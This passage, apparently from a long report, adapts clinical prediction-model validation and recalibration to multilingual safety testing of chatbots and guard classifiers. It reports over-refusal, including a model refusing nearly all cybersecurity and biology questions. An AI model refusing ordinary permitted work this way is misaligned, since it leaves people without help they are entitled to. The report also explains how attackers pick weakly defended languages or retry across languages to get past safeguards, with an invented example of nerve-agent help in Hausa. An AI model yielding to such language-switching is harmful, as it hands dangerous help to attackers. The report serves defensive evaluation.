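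Native speakers rated 945 translations into Bengali, Chinese and Thai, and found that 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had noticeable problems. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across all prompts. A bad translation can still ruin the result for one prompt, but most prompts were translated adequately and differ in τ for other reasons. The 1% may be too low, because it comes from automated quality scores that agreed only weakly with the native speakers' ratings. However, those ratings also had almost no correlation with τ.

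Cultural differences explain some of the rest. The native speakers looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One Bengali prompt asked for a politician's Social Security number, which has no exact equivalent in some countries. However, theft and weapons, which people everywhere understand, had some of the highest values of τ.

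The most important finding for predicting results in a new language may be that τ is so irregular. The language and the type of harm together explained only 8.2% of its variation, so knowing that a prompt is about theft and is written in Swahili does little to predict whether it will cause unexpected trouble.

### Predicting a language left out of the data

The researchers also left out each language in turn and used the formula to predict the responses in that language. The AUC averaged 0.875 and ranged from 0.765 to 0.910 across languages.

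This is a good result, but the task was easier than it sounds because only the language was new. The formula already contained estimates, based on the other nine languages, of how safe each model was and how hard each request was. Using only each model's average rate gave an AUC of 0.701, so knowing the requests helped a lot. The researchers didn't compare the formula with a simpler method that combines each model's average with each request's average in the other languages. That method might have done nearly as well. The test also doesn't show how the formula would handle harms suggested by speakers of the new language.

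For a language missing from the data, the AUC was 0.875 with or without τ, because estimating how a prompt behaves in a language requires responses in that language. Including τ did help when the researchers predicted randomly chosen missing responses in languages the formula had data on, raising the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939.

The AUC also doesn't test the predicted rate of unsafe responses. That rate depends heavily on γ, which is unknown for a language that isn't in the data. Here are the unsafe rates that the formula gives for three invented prompts, with θ at 2, α at 2 and two possible values of γ:

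| Prompt | Unsafe rate if γ is 0 | Unsafe rate if γ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (β = 0) | 2% | 7% |
| Medium (β = 0.5) | 5% | 17% |
| Hard (β = 1) | 12% | 35% |
| Average | 6% | 20% |

The prompts are in the same order in both columns, so the AUC would be the same too. (If α varied between prompts, γ could change the order somewhat.) But one forecast is more than three times the other. The researchers don't report how they set γ for the missing languages, and they report calibration only for the random split. Their result is therefore evidence that the formula can rank prompts and models by risk in a new language, but not that it can predict how risky the language is.

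Clinical research suggests that the predicted rate at an untested site may be inaccurate. Ploddi and colleagues describe a study that combined models from several American healthcare databases and tested the combination on a database it had left out. Discrimination improved, but calibration was poor.

A fair test would fix a rule for γ in advance and compare the predicted rate with the actual one for each missing language. The simplest rule is to use the average of the other languages. Suppose nine languages have an average γ of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. For the medium prompt, the predicted unsafe rate in a tenth language would be 7%, but the 95% prediction interval would run from 1% to 34%. If native speakers instead judged answers to 300 independent prompts in that language and found 7% unsafe, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

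## Adjusting safeguards at a site

When a clinical prediction model performs poorly at a new hospital, researchers can often adjust it instead of building a new one. A small adjustment changes one number and needs data from few local patients, while a large one replaces most of the model. Developers can adjust a guard classifier in much the same way, and some measures they use on chatbots roughly correspond to the larger clinical adjustments.

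### Four ways to update a clinical model

Let S be the sum that the original model calculates for a patient, which is the logarithm of the predicted odds. These are the standard updates:

| Update | New log odds | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | a + S | 1 |
| New intercept and slope | a + b × S | 2 |
| Re-estimated coefficients | a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ | k + 1 |
| Added predictors | a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + c₁z₁ + … + cₘzₘ | k + m + 1 |

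The x's are the k patient characteristics in the original model, and the z's are m new ones, such as an extra blood test.

A new intercept adds the same amount to every patient's log odds, and a new slope multiplies them all by the same positive number. Neither changes the order of the patients, so the c-statistic stays the same. Re-estimating the coefficients can change the order, because age may now count for more and blood pressure for less. However, Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, found that recalibration can also change discrimination in models with more than two possible outcomes, which would matter for a guard that sorts prompts into several types of harm.

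A new intercept isn't always enough. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, a paper on lung inflammation after radiotherapy, a new intercept reduced the calibration intercept from 1.8 to almost zero but left the slope wrong. Updating both the intercept and the slope corrected the calibration but did not improve discrimination. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that updating both may still fail if the predictors have different effects at the new site, in which case researchers may have to re-estimate the coefficients.

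A recalibration can also go out of date. In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in-hospital child mortality*, Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023) tested a Malawian model of deaths from childhood pneumonia in 20 Kenyan hospitals. The odds of death were about 2.2 times what the model predicted. They calculated that they needed at least 1,619 children to recalibrate it, and they had 30,343. The new intercept and slope fitted those children well, but the model again predicted slightly too few deaths among children admitted from 2019 to 2021. By then, the share of children with severe oxygen shortage had risen from 13% to 24%.

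### Why small updates often work better

Re-estimating every coefficient discards the information from the original patients. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, measured the effect of this loss on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They updated the model every three months from 2010 to 2015, using only the latest quarter's patients, and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. A typical quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths.

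| Update every quarter | Numbers re-estimated | c-statistic | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 1 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope | 2 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| All coefficients | 15 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

(The c-statistic changes slightly even with a new intercept because the table combines quarters with different intercepts.) A slope of 0.02 means that the refitted model's predictions were far too extreme. One common rule is to have at least 20 deaths per coefficient, or roughly 300 here. As the researchers used more quarters of data, refitting came to perform as well as recalibration, but never better.

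Fitting a new model can work better than updating existing ones when sites differ a lot. Martin, Mamas and colleagues (2017), in *A multiple-model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, simulated a hospital with 200 patients and five existing models from elsewhere. When the predictors had the same effects everywhere, recalibrating and combining the existing models gave a c-statistic of 0.712, compared with 0.681 for a new model. When the effects differed most, the new model did better (0.760 compared with 0.728).

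Van Calster and colleagues propose a statistical test for choosing the size of the update. Researchers first check whether refitting the whole model fits the local data significantly better than leaving it alone. If it does, they compare refitting against updating only the intercept, then against updating the intercept and slope, and choose the first of these that refitting doesn't significantly beat. The test can still choose poorly when data are scarce. In the lung transplant study, with one quarter of data, it sometimes chose to refit and did worse than simple recalibration.

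### A guard classifier in a new language

Suppose a guard predicts that 4% of prompts in language L are harmful on average, but native speakers label 10% as harmful. If its scores vary little, the new intercept is about

ln(0.10 / 0.90) − ln(0.04 / 0.96) ≈ 0.98

The adjustment would have to be larger if the scores varied more. Adding 0.98 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.67. For a prompt scored at 20%, this raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.67, which is a probability of 40%. If the company blocks prompts at 30%, the guard used to let this prompt through and now blocks it.

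Suppose 500 of every 10,000 prompts score about 20%. If the new probability is right, 200 of these are harmful and 300 are benign. The update stops the 200 harmful prompts but also blocks the 300 benign ones, about one in 30 of all benign prompts in L. The company could get the same result by keeping the old scores and lowering the threshold in L to 14%. Recalibration is more useful than a lower threshold if staff also read the scores as probabilities.

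A guard may also need a new slope because its scores are too extreme. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the log odds by a number T, which is the same as a slope of 1/T and no new intercept. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on six general-purpose models acting as moderators of English text. All six were overconfident, with the best T between 2.7 and 9.0, and the correction reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

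Temperature scaling changed none of the decisions, because Hu used a threshold of 50% and scaling never moves a score across 50%. Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of benign texts. At a lower threshold, temperature scaling can change decisions. At a temperature of 4, a score of 10% becomes 37%, so a company that blocks at 30% would start blocking that text.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* found that, for dedicated guards, temperature scaling helped more with chatbots' responses, while contextual calibration helped more with users' prompts. Contextual calibration corrects for the score a guard gives to meaningless text. It needs no labeled examples, which is an advantage in languages with few qualified labelers.

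None of these adjustments helps a guard that can't distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones in L, because any threshold that blocks most harmful prompts will also block most benign ones.

Some chatbots may need only a new threshold for refusing prompts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three older open models, which refused 88% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 44% in low-resource ones. A harmfulness score calculated from the models' internal activity still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, but harmful prompts scored lower than in high-resource languages.

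One or two labeled examples of each kind were often enough to set a better threshold. Adjusting the threshold usually worked better than learning a new score from so few examples in the local language, much as recalibration beat refitting for lung transplants. With 32 examples of each kind, the researchers could also use the score to steer the models' answers. The refusal rate for harmful prompts was then 54.5 percentage points higher than for harmless ones, compared with 33.6 points for the better of two existing methods.

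Oppong and colleagues are less optimistic, since they found only a weak link between low-resource prompts and the models' English safety signal. Both studies included Amharic and Swahili. They may disagree because Aziz and colleagues built their score from ten languages rather than English alone.

### Translation and local system prompts

A company can translate each prompt into English before passing it to the guard. This changes the guard's input but not the guard, as when a hospital converts its laboratory results into the units a model uses. The guard can then work in its strongest language, but the meaning of slang or a veiled threat may be lost in translation.

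Translation can improve a chatbot's answers too. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani translated requests into English and the answers back into the original language. For versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters, this gave more fluent and correct answers in lower-resource European languages than answering directly. It brought little benefit for versions with 70 billion parameters. The comparison measured the quality of ordinary answers, not their safety.

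A developer can also write a system prompt for each site, for example with local emergency numbers and rules for uncertain cases. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's English tests, system prompts mostly moved the threshold for refusing, so this measure may be more like a new intercept than a larger update.

Safety instructions that work in English can also increase harmful behavior in another language. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated conversations among groups of ten AI agents and gave safety instructions to some of them. As the share of instructed agents rose, harmful group behavior fell in English but increased in Japanese. The intended benefit appeared in only eight of 16 languages. Fukui devised the index of harmful behavior himself, and the Japanese result depended on the model. Even so, a developer who translates a system prompt should test it again in the new language.

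### Safety training in many languages

Further training is the closest match to re-estimating coefficients, because it changes the model itself. For the RefusEU dataset, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani collected harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. They trained two Llama models from which other people had removed the ability to refuse. These are the average attack success rates in the 12 languages:

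| Training data | Examples | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages equally | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Balanced training was clearly best for the larger model. After English-only training, attacks on it succeeded 0.05% of the time in English and 19.8% in Slovenian. Balanced training lowered the Slovenian rate to 1.5%. It used 12 times as many examples, which could explain part of its advantage. But covering the language itself probably mattered too, because attacks in Slovenian still succeeded 11.1% of the time after training on six languages, which also used plenty of data.

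The smaller model did slightly better with English-only training, although the paper's text describes balanced training as best for both models. But English-only training also made it much more likely to reply in the wrong language, for example to users writing in German or Czech. Average scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell by no more than about 0.3 points in any of these runs. The main results don't cover how often the models refuse benign prompts, and training only on refusals could easily make such refusals more common.

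There is little sign that safety training in one language makes a model less safe in others. RefusEU also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, and attack success fell in all 12 languages every time. Training on Latvian reduced attack success in English from 75% to 35%, and training on English reduced it in Latvian from 54% to 6%. This is a weak test, because the model was already poor at refusing before this training and had little safety to lose.

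Better evidence comes from Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, who gave finished models more safety training in 44 languages. Languages left out of the training improved almost as much as those in it. Miao and colleagues also found improvements in languages they had left out. The costs of Neuwinger and colleagues' training appeared elsewhere:

| Model | Attack success | Benign prompts refused | School math problems solved |
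|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63% → 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84% → 69% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83% → 76% |

Olmo became much safer but also refused seven times as many benign prompts. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because the benign prompts closely resembled harmful ones and human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the benign labels. The researchers think the drop in math performance may partly reflect the quality of the general training data they mixed in.

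Training unrelated to safety may be riskier. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the effect of harmless training data on safety depended on the data's language, and that the changes were larger in small models. A company that trains a small model on Hausa customer-service conversations should therefore repeat its safety tests in both English and Hausa.

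Adding examples of local harms is roughly like adding a predictor, because both give the model information it lacked. Neuwinger and colleagues removed the harmful words from English prompts, translated what was left, and filled the gaps with either generic terms or local groups, institutions and events. The two versions, otherwise worded the same, got unsafe answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one version got one in both. Training or testing on translations alone would therefore miss some of the requests that get unsafe answers.

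Quality checks can remove the examples that make local data useful. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a guard trained on culturally adapted text. Its developers translated each example and then back into English, and kept it only if an English guard's safety label stayed the same. This catches bad translations, but it could also discard a local insult that sounds harmless in English.

### Finding the cause first

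All of these measures assume that the safeguard is what needs changing. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that medical researchers too often adjust a model as soon as they find poor calibration, without asking what caused it. In their hypothetical example, hospital B recalibrates a cancer recurrence model developed at hospital A, but the model was poorly calibrated there because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumors differently. If hospital A's grading method is the usual one, most other hospitals should use the original model, and so should hospital B if it is about to adopt that method.

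One of their real examples is a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk. The model was built with data from a trial that asked every man about his family history. Ordinary medical records may mention a relative's cancer only if it was serious, which would make family history a stronger warning sign in the records than in the trial. Any hospital that relies on ordinary records can use this explanation, whereas a new intercept is useful only at the hospital that calculated it.

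The guard in language L could have predicted 4% instead of 10% for several reasons:

| Possible cause | How to check | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| People send more harmful prompts in L | Compare the mix of prompts with other languages | New intercept |
| The labels are wrong | Ask other native speakers to relabel a sample | Correct the labels and leave the guard alone |
| The prompts come from a brief wave of scams | Test prompts from other months | Temporary change |
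| The guard misreads L | Check how well it ranks prompts in L | Retrain it, or translate the prompts |

Wrong labels are a serious possibility. If only 4% of the prompts are harmful and the labelers wrongly mark one benign prompt in 16 as harmful, they will report a rate of 10%. In that case the guard's original scores were accurate, and recalibrating to these labels would make them too high. The guard would then block all 500 prompts it had scored at 20%, of which 100 are harmful and 400 are benign. Errors of this size are plausible when automated judges supply the labels. Miao and colleagues found that two such judges agreed on 97% of responses in English but only 65% in Swahili.

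A new intercept can also hide a fault in the guard. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how guards can learn the shortcut of giving a higher harm score to any text in a non-Latin script. Suppose a developer notices too many false alarms in Bengali and lowers the intercept for the whole language. The average score would look right, but people also type Bengali in Latin letters. Those messages never had inflated scores, so the guard would now miss more of the harmful ones. HaloGuard's developers tried to build training data in which script doesn't predict harm. Such data would help in both scripts and in other languages.

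Swaminathan and colleagues accept that finding the cause takes expertise and data that a hospital may lack, and they don't oppose recalibration once someone has looked for the cause. Their argument is weaker when delay is dangerous. If a guard is missing a fraud that is emptying people's bank accounts, a company can reasonably lower the threshold before investigating, as long as it treats the change as temporary.

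They also point out that "local" has no agreed definition. Patients in London may differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris, and a separate study for each of the roughly 5,000 American hospitals with intensive care units would be impractical. A developer faces the same problem in deciding whether Bengali needs one adjustment, one each for India and Bangladesh, or one for every script and dialect.

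### Local rules or a common standard

Recalibration makes a guard agree with its labels, and therefore with whatever rules the labelers followed. If they applied local law, a new intercept will move the guard toward local law, even if nobody at the company decided that it should. *BabelSafe* takes its rules from regional regulators, so it tests guards against something close to a local standard, but statistical methods can't determine whether that standard is the right one.

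One argument for local rules is that harm depends on where people live. Advice to carry pepper spray may protect someone in one country and get them arrested in another. Companies also have to obey the law where they operate. A common standard isn't neutral either, because at present a few companies in the United States and China would write most of it. People in Nigeria or Bangladesh have a good claim to decide which risks matter most to them.

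The case for a common standard is that local laws and norms can be harmful. Some governments punish criticism of their leaders, and some countries outlaw gay relationships. A guard that enforced those laws would refuse help to the people who most need it. Local norms are often only the majority's norms. A user's language also doesn't reliably show which laws apply, since Arabic speakers, for example, live under many legal systems. If safeguards varied by language, anyone could switch languages to find the most permissive rules.

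A company could combine uniform and local standards by setting the same limits everywhere on help with nerve agents or child abuse and using local rules for subjects such as gambling. This settles the easy cases but not politics, religion and sexuality, where the two standards conflict most.

Researchers can at least show a company how much the choice of rules matters by having people label the same prompts under both sets. Suppose 10% of prompts in L are harmful under the local rules and 4% under the common rules, all of them within that 10%. The 6% of prompts that are harmful only under the local rules reflect a disagreement about values, not an error in the guard's calibration. Someone at the company should read a sample of them before changing the intercept. They might find a local scam that the common rules don't cover, or a gay teenager's request for advice.

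## Deciding on deployment and repeating the test

Once a company has tested its safeguards in a new language, it has to decide whether they are good enough to launch in that language. A c-statistic or a failure rate isn't enough to decide this, because neither reflects how much worse it is to miss a harmful prompt than to block a benign one.

### Net benefit

Clinical researchers combine the two kinds of error in a measure called net benefit. Riley and colleagues explain that it requires a threshold probability, the risk at or above which doctors would act. With a threshold of 5%, doctors are just willing to treat a group in which one patient in 20 has the disease. They must therefore think that treating one sick patient is worth 19 unnecessary treatments, so each false positive counts 1/19 as much as a true positive. In general, for a threshold t,

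net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)] / number of cases

Suppose a company receives 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are harmful, and sets the threshold at 5%. Guard A catches 40 harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 95 benign ones, so its net benefit is (40 − 95/19) / 1,000 = 0.035. This makes it as useful as a guard that catches 35 harmful prompts and blocks no benign ones. Guard B catches 25 harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 10 benign ones, so its net benefit is about 0.024.

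The result can change with the threshold. A decision curve shows net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the results of acting in every case and in none. Here are four points on the curves for the two guards:

| Threshold | Wrong blocks that one caught harmful prompt is worth | Guard A | Guard B | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0 |
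| 20% | 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 | −0.188 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.055 | 0.015 | −0.900 |

Blocking nothing always scores 0. Guard B becomes the better choice at thresholds above 15%, and below about 1.2% the company would do best to block every prompt. (This assumes that each guard's decisions are fixed. If a guard gives well-calibrated scores, the company can block at the chosen threshold instead.)

Net benefit also depends on how common harmful prompts are. If guard A were just as accurate at a site with only 5 harmful prompts per 1,000, it would catch 4 of the 5 and wrongly block about 100 harmless prompts. At a 5% threshold, its net benefit would be −0.001, so the company would be slightly better off without it.

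A badly calibrated model can still be useful. Riley and colleagues describe a model that predicts the risk of death after a heart attack. It overestimates high risks, but doctors would probably treat those patients the same way if they knew the true risk. The model is well calibrated for risks between 5% and 10%, where the treatment decision is more likely to change.

### Who sets the weights

Riley and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold before the analysis, in discussion with clinical experts and patients. They expect a range of thresholds, because people weigh benefits and harms differently. A company that chose its threshold after seeing the results could pick one that made its guard look good.

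Companies usually choose the threshold for guard classifiers, but errors mostly harm other people. Users lose help when a guard blocks a benign prompt, and the victims of a missed fraud may never have used the product. Native speakers should therefore help choose the threshold as well as label prompts.

The threshold should be very low for help with biological weapons and much higher for rude jokes. It is harder to set for self-harm, because a wrong refusal can also hurt someone. If a guard blocks a parent who asks what to do about a child's overdose, the harm is far greater than annoyance.

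The threshold for a given harm should normally be the same in every language. If a company lowers it in Hausa only because it hasn't done enough testing in Hausa, Hausa speakers get more wrong refusals.

Developers already make such choices. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities, risks and safety tests, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and accepted that its filters would block some benign requests. Such filters can greatly hinder people who work in cybersecurity or biology. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its questions in these fields. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer benign requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

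### Attackers can choose the language

Patients don't choose a hospital in order to defeat its prediction model. Attackers can choose a language for exactly that reason, and translation software lets them use one they don't speak. Here are invented results for a chatbot:

| Language | Share of harmful prompts | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 1% |
| Spanish | 15% | 2% |
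| Hausa | 5% | 30% |

The average rate of unsafe answers is 2.6%, but anyone who wants help with a nerve agent, wherever they live, can ask in Hausa and get it about 30% of the time. Halving the English rate would lower the average to 2.2% without changing the rate in Hausa.

For ordinary users, the local rate matters. If the chatbot handles Hausa badly, its good results in English don't help a Hausa speaker who asks about a medicine, but a Spanish speaker who asks the same question is no less safe.

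An attacker can succeed even more often by trying the same request in several languages, as the MultiJail results for GPT-4 showed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a worst-case measure for repeated attacks, in which the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. Researchers could apply this to languages by counting a request as a failure if it gets harmful help in any language tested.

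Delaying a launch in Hausa by leaving it off the list of supported languages may protect Hausa speakers from bad medical advice, but it won't stop attackers if the model still understands Hausa. For the most dangerous subjects, a company needs safeguards in every language the model can use. A prediction interval for one new language isn't enough to assess these safeguards, because an attacker can try many languages and use the one where they are weakest.

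Attackers can also choose between products. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.3% of harmful requests through the API without a system prompt, compared with 0.5% on Claude.ai. These rates probably overstate the danger, because Anthropic tested the model without additional safeguards that it uses in its products. The grading was also strict, and many flagged responses discouraged drug use but included practical details.

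The language in which a model's safety behavior is weakest isn't always the most useful to an attacker. A model that writes poor Hausa may give useless instructions, although the attacker can ask in Hausa for an answer in English. Tests like these don't show how often real attackers switch languages.

### How prediction models go out of date

A launch decision that was right at the time can become wrong later. A well-known medical example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of death from heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, its predicted risks rose while actual mortality fell.

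Van Calster and colleagues report that the patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised the formula's predictions. Anesthesia, surgery and aftercare had also improved, which may have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients, but the formula didn't account for the better care.

An aging population can't explain all of the change, because the same thing happened within age groups. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* compares results from 2002 and 2016:

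| Age | Predicted mortality, 2002 | Actual mortality, 2002 | Predicted mortality, 2016 | Actual mortality, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 79 | 7.9% | 5.1% | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| 80 or over | 14.2% | 8.9% | 15.0% | 4.4% |

In both groups, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell from about 0.6 to 0.3.

More complex models have the same problem. Van Calster and colleagues describe several models of kidney injury, including neural networks, that researchers built with data from American veterans' hospitals in 2003. Over the years to 2012, all of them increasingly overestimated the risk, although their c-statistics stayed around 0.75.

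Researchers eventually replaced EuroSCORE with EuroSCORE II, built with data from 22,381 patients in 43 countries. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* tested both models on 2,296 patients at one Dutch hospital and concluded that the new one underestimated mortality. The old model's predictions were much too high, while the new model's median prediction was 1.6% and 2.4% of patients died. The size of the new model's error is unclear because a few high-risk patients can raise the average prediction well above the median.

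### Local tests or tests at many sites

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterward. The hospital would first test the model on old records, then run it in silent mode, recording its predictions for current patients and comparing them with what happened. The hospital would use the results to adjust the model.

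They argue that researchers often choose outside datasets for their availability, not for how well they represent the patients who will be affected. They would be suspicious if a model of hospital readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between those cities. A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do with its predictions, which varies between hospitals.

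The paper is a two-page letter with no new data comparing the two approaches. It mainly criticizes trusting a model after tests on one or a few outside datasets, and its argument is less convincing against large studies of many sites. A small hospital may have too few deaths to test a model well. A poor result at one hospital doesn't show whether the fault is local or general. A hospital choosing between models also needs evidence before it installs one. Van Calster and colleagues recommend both multi-site studies and local tests, followed by monitoring.

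Both are necessary for language models too, but different organizations can do them. A Kenyan bank can test its chatbot on its own customers' questions in Swahili, but it can't search 50 languages for weaknesses attackers might use. The model's developer can run that search once for all its customers.

Silent mode suits guard classifiers well. A company can have a new guard score real prompts while the old one still does the blocking, then ask native speakers to label a sample. Native speakers can label even the prompts that a guard blocked, whereas in medicine, when doctors act on a prediction and prevent a death, researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise. But users may reword their requests after a block, so a silent test doesn't fully predict what they will send once the new guard is active.

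### When to repeat a test

EuroSCORE's formula stayed the same while patients and care changed. With a chatbot, both the users and the model change, and the model can change within weeks. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. If a study takes a year, few people may still be using the model it tested when the results come out.

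A newer version of a model can be less safe than the last. On the API without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmful responses to 3.1% of harmful requests and Fable 5.1 to 5.3%. On Claude.ai, the two versions had almost the same rate. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 without a system prompt couldn't have assumed that its old results still held for Fable 5.1.

Companies should decide in advance what will trigger a new test. These are reasonable triggers:

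| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version or safety training | All languages and attacks, before release |
| New system prompt, filter or tool | The whole product, in each language it serves |
| New language, country or type of user | Prompts from the new site |
| New jailbreak, scam or serious incident | That attack in many languages |
| New LLM judge | Old answers, with both judges and a human-labeled sample |
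| Sudden change in blocks or complaints | A labeled sample from that site |
| No known change for several months | A fresh sample of local prompts |

Monitoring limits need to be wide enough to avoid frequent false alarms. Suppose a guard normally blocks 1% of 10,000 independent Bengali prompts a week. The number blocked would usually vary between 80 and 120 by chance alone. If the company investigated every result outside this range in 20 such languages, it would have about one false alarm a week. A range of 70 to 130 would reduce this to about three a year. But a stable block rate doesn't prove that the guard still works, because it may be missing a new scam, so staff also need to read some of the prompts it allows.

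Cost limits how often companies can do all this. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) observes that safety tests tend to be either easy to create but static, or dynamic but expensive. A practical compromise is to run a fixed set of translated prompts automatically on every new version and, less often, have native speakers check a random sample of answers and write new prompts. Fixed prompts become less informative if developers train on similar ones. OpenAI partly addresses this in its jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it didn't use to generate training data.

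Each new test should include the old version of the model, with the same prompts and judge. OpenAI and Anthropic warn that their evaluations change over time, so a difference between two system cards may come from a change in the test rather than in the model.

### What to report

Medical journals ask researchers to follow TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models. According to Riley and colleagues, it recommends that researchers specify every performance measure they calculated and report at least calibration and discrimination, with confidence intervals. TRIPOD-Cluster extends the guideline to data from several hospitals or studies, and TRIPOD-LLM to language models in medicine. None of them was designed for multilingual safety tests, but researchers could adapt them as follows:

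| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended languages, countries, users and product |
| Version | The model, system prompt, filters and test dates |
| Prompts | Their source, number and type, how anyone translated them, and how many times each one ran |
| Labels | The definitions, the judge, and its agreement with native speakers in each language |
| Results by site | Counts of unsafe answers, refusals, non-engagement and over-refusals, with confidence intervals |
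| Guard scores | Discrimination and calibration in each language |
| Variation | The worst site and the spread between sites |
| Decision | The threshold, who chose it and the net benefit |
| Updates | Changes since the last test, and results for both versions on the same prompts |

Recent system cards cover parts of this list. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 lists the seven languages used in its single-request tests: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It gives margins of error, reports over-refusal, and reports the API and Claude.ai separately, but it combines the results for all seven languages into one rate.

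That rate still limits how low the worst language could have scored. If each language had the same number of prompts, the harmless rate of 99.53% on Claude.ai would mean that no language scored below about 96.7%, even if the other six were perfect. The API rate of 94.67% is much less reassuring, because one language could have scored as low as 62.7%. Neither figure covers Swahili, Hausa or Bengali, which Anthropic didn't include in this test.

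OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card breaks down its main content-safety results by type of harm, not by language. The benchmark uses difficult conversations based on real use, which OpenAI described in its earlier GPT-5 card as covering multiple languages. The GPT-6 Astra card does include a dated change log, with a correction to misconfigured health tests. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for an older model, has one line on multilingual safety, which reports only the change from Gemini 3.0 Pro. That change doesn't show how safe the model is, because a small improvement could come from a model that was already very safe or from one that is still unsafe.

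Testing a model in several languages doesn't necessarily test its safety in those languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content under a written policy, on general knowledge questions in 14 languages. *Technical report: Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that this test doesn't directly assess how well the model classifies content.

Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) includes safety tests in 18 languages. But developers could publish more of the results they already have. Anthropic, for example, must have separate results for its seven languages to be able to combine them.

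A table of results by language would show attackers which languages to try first, which is one good reason for caution about publishing it. Developers could give the most sensitive figures, such as those on biological weapons, to government testers and publish them after fixing the weakness. The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason to withhold results on medical advice or self-harm, because speakers of a language need to know how well the product works for them.
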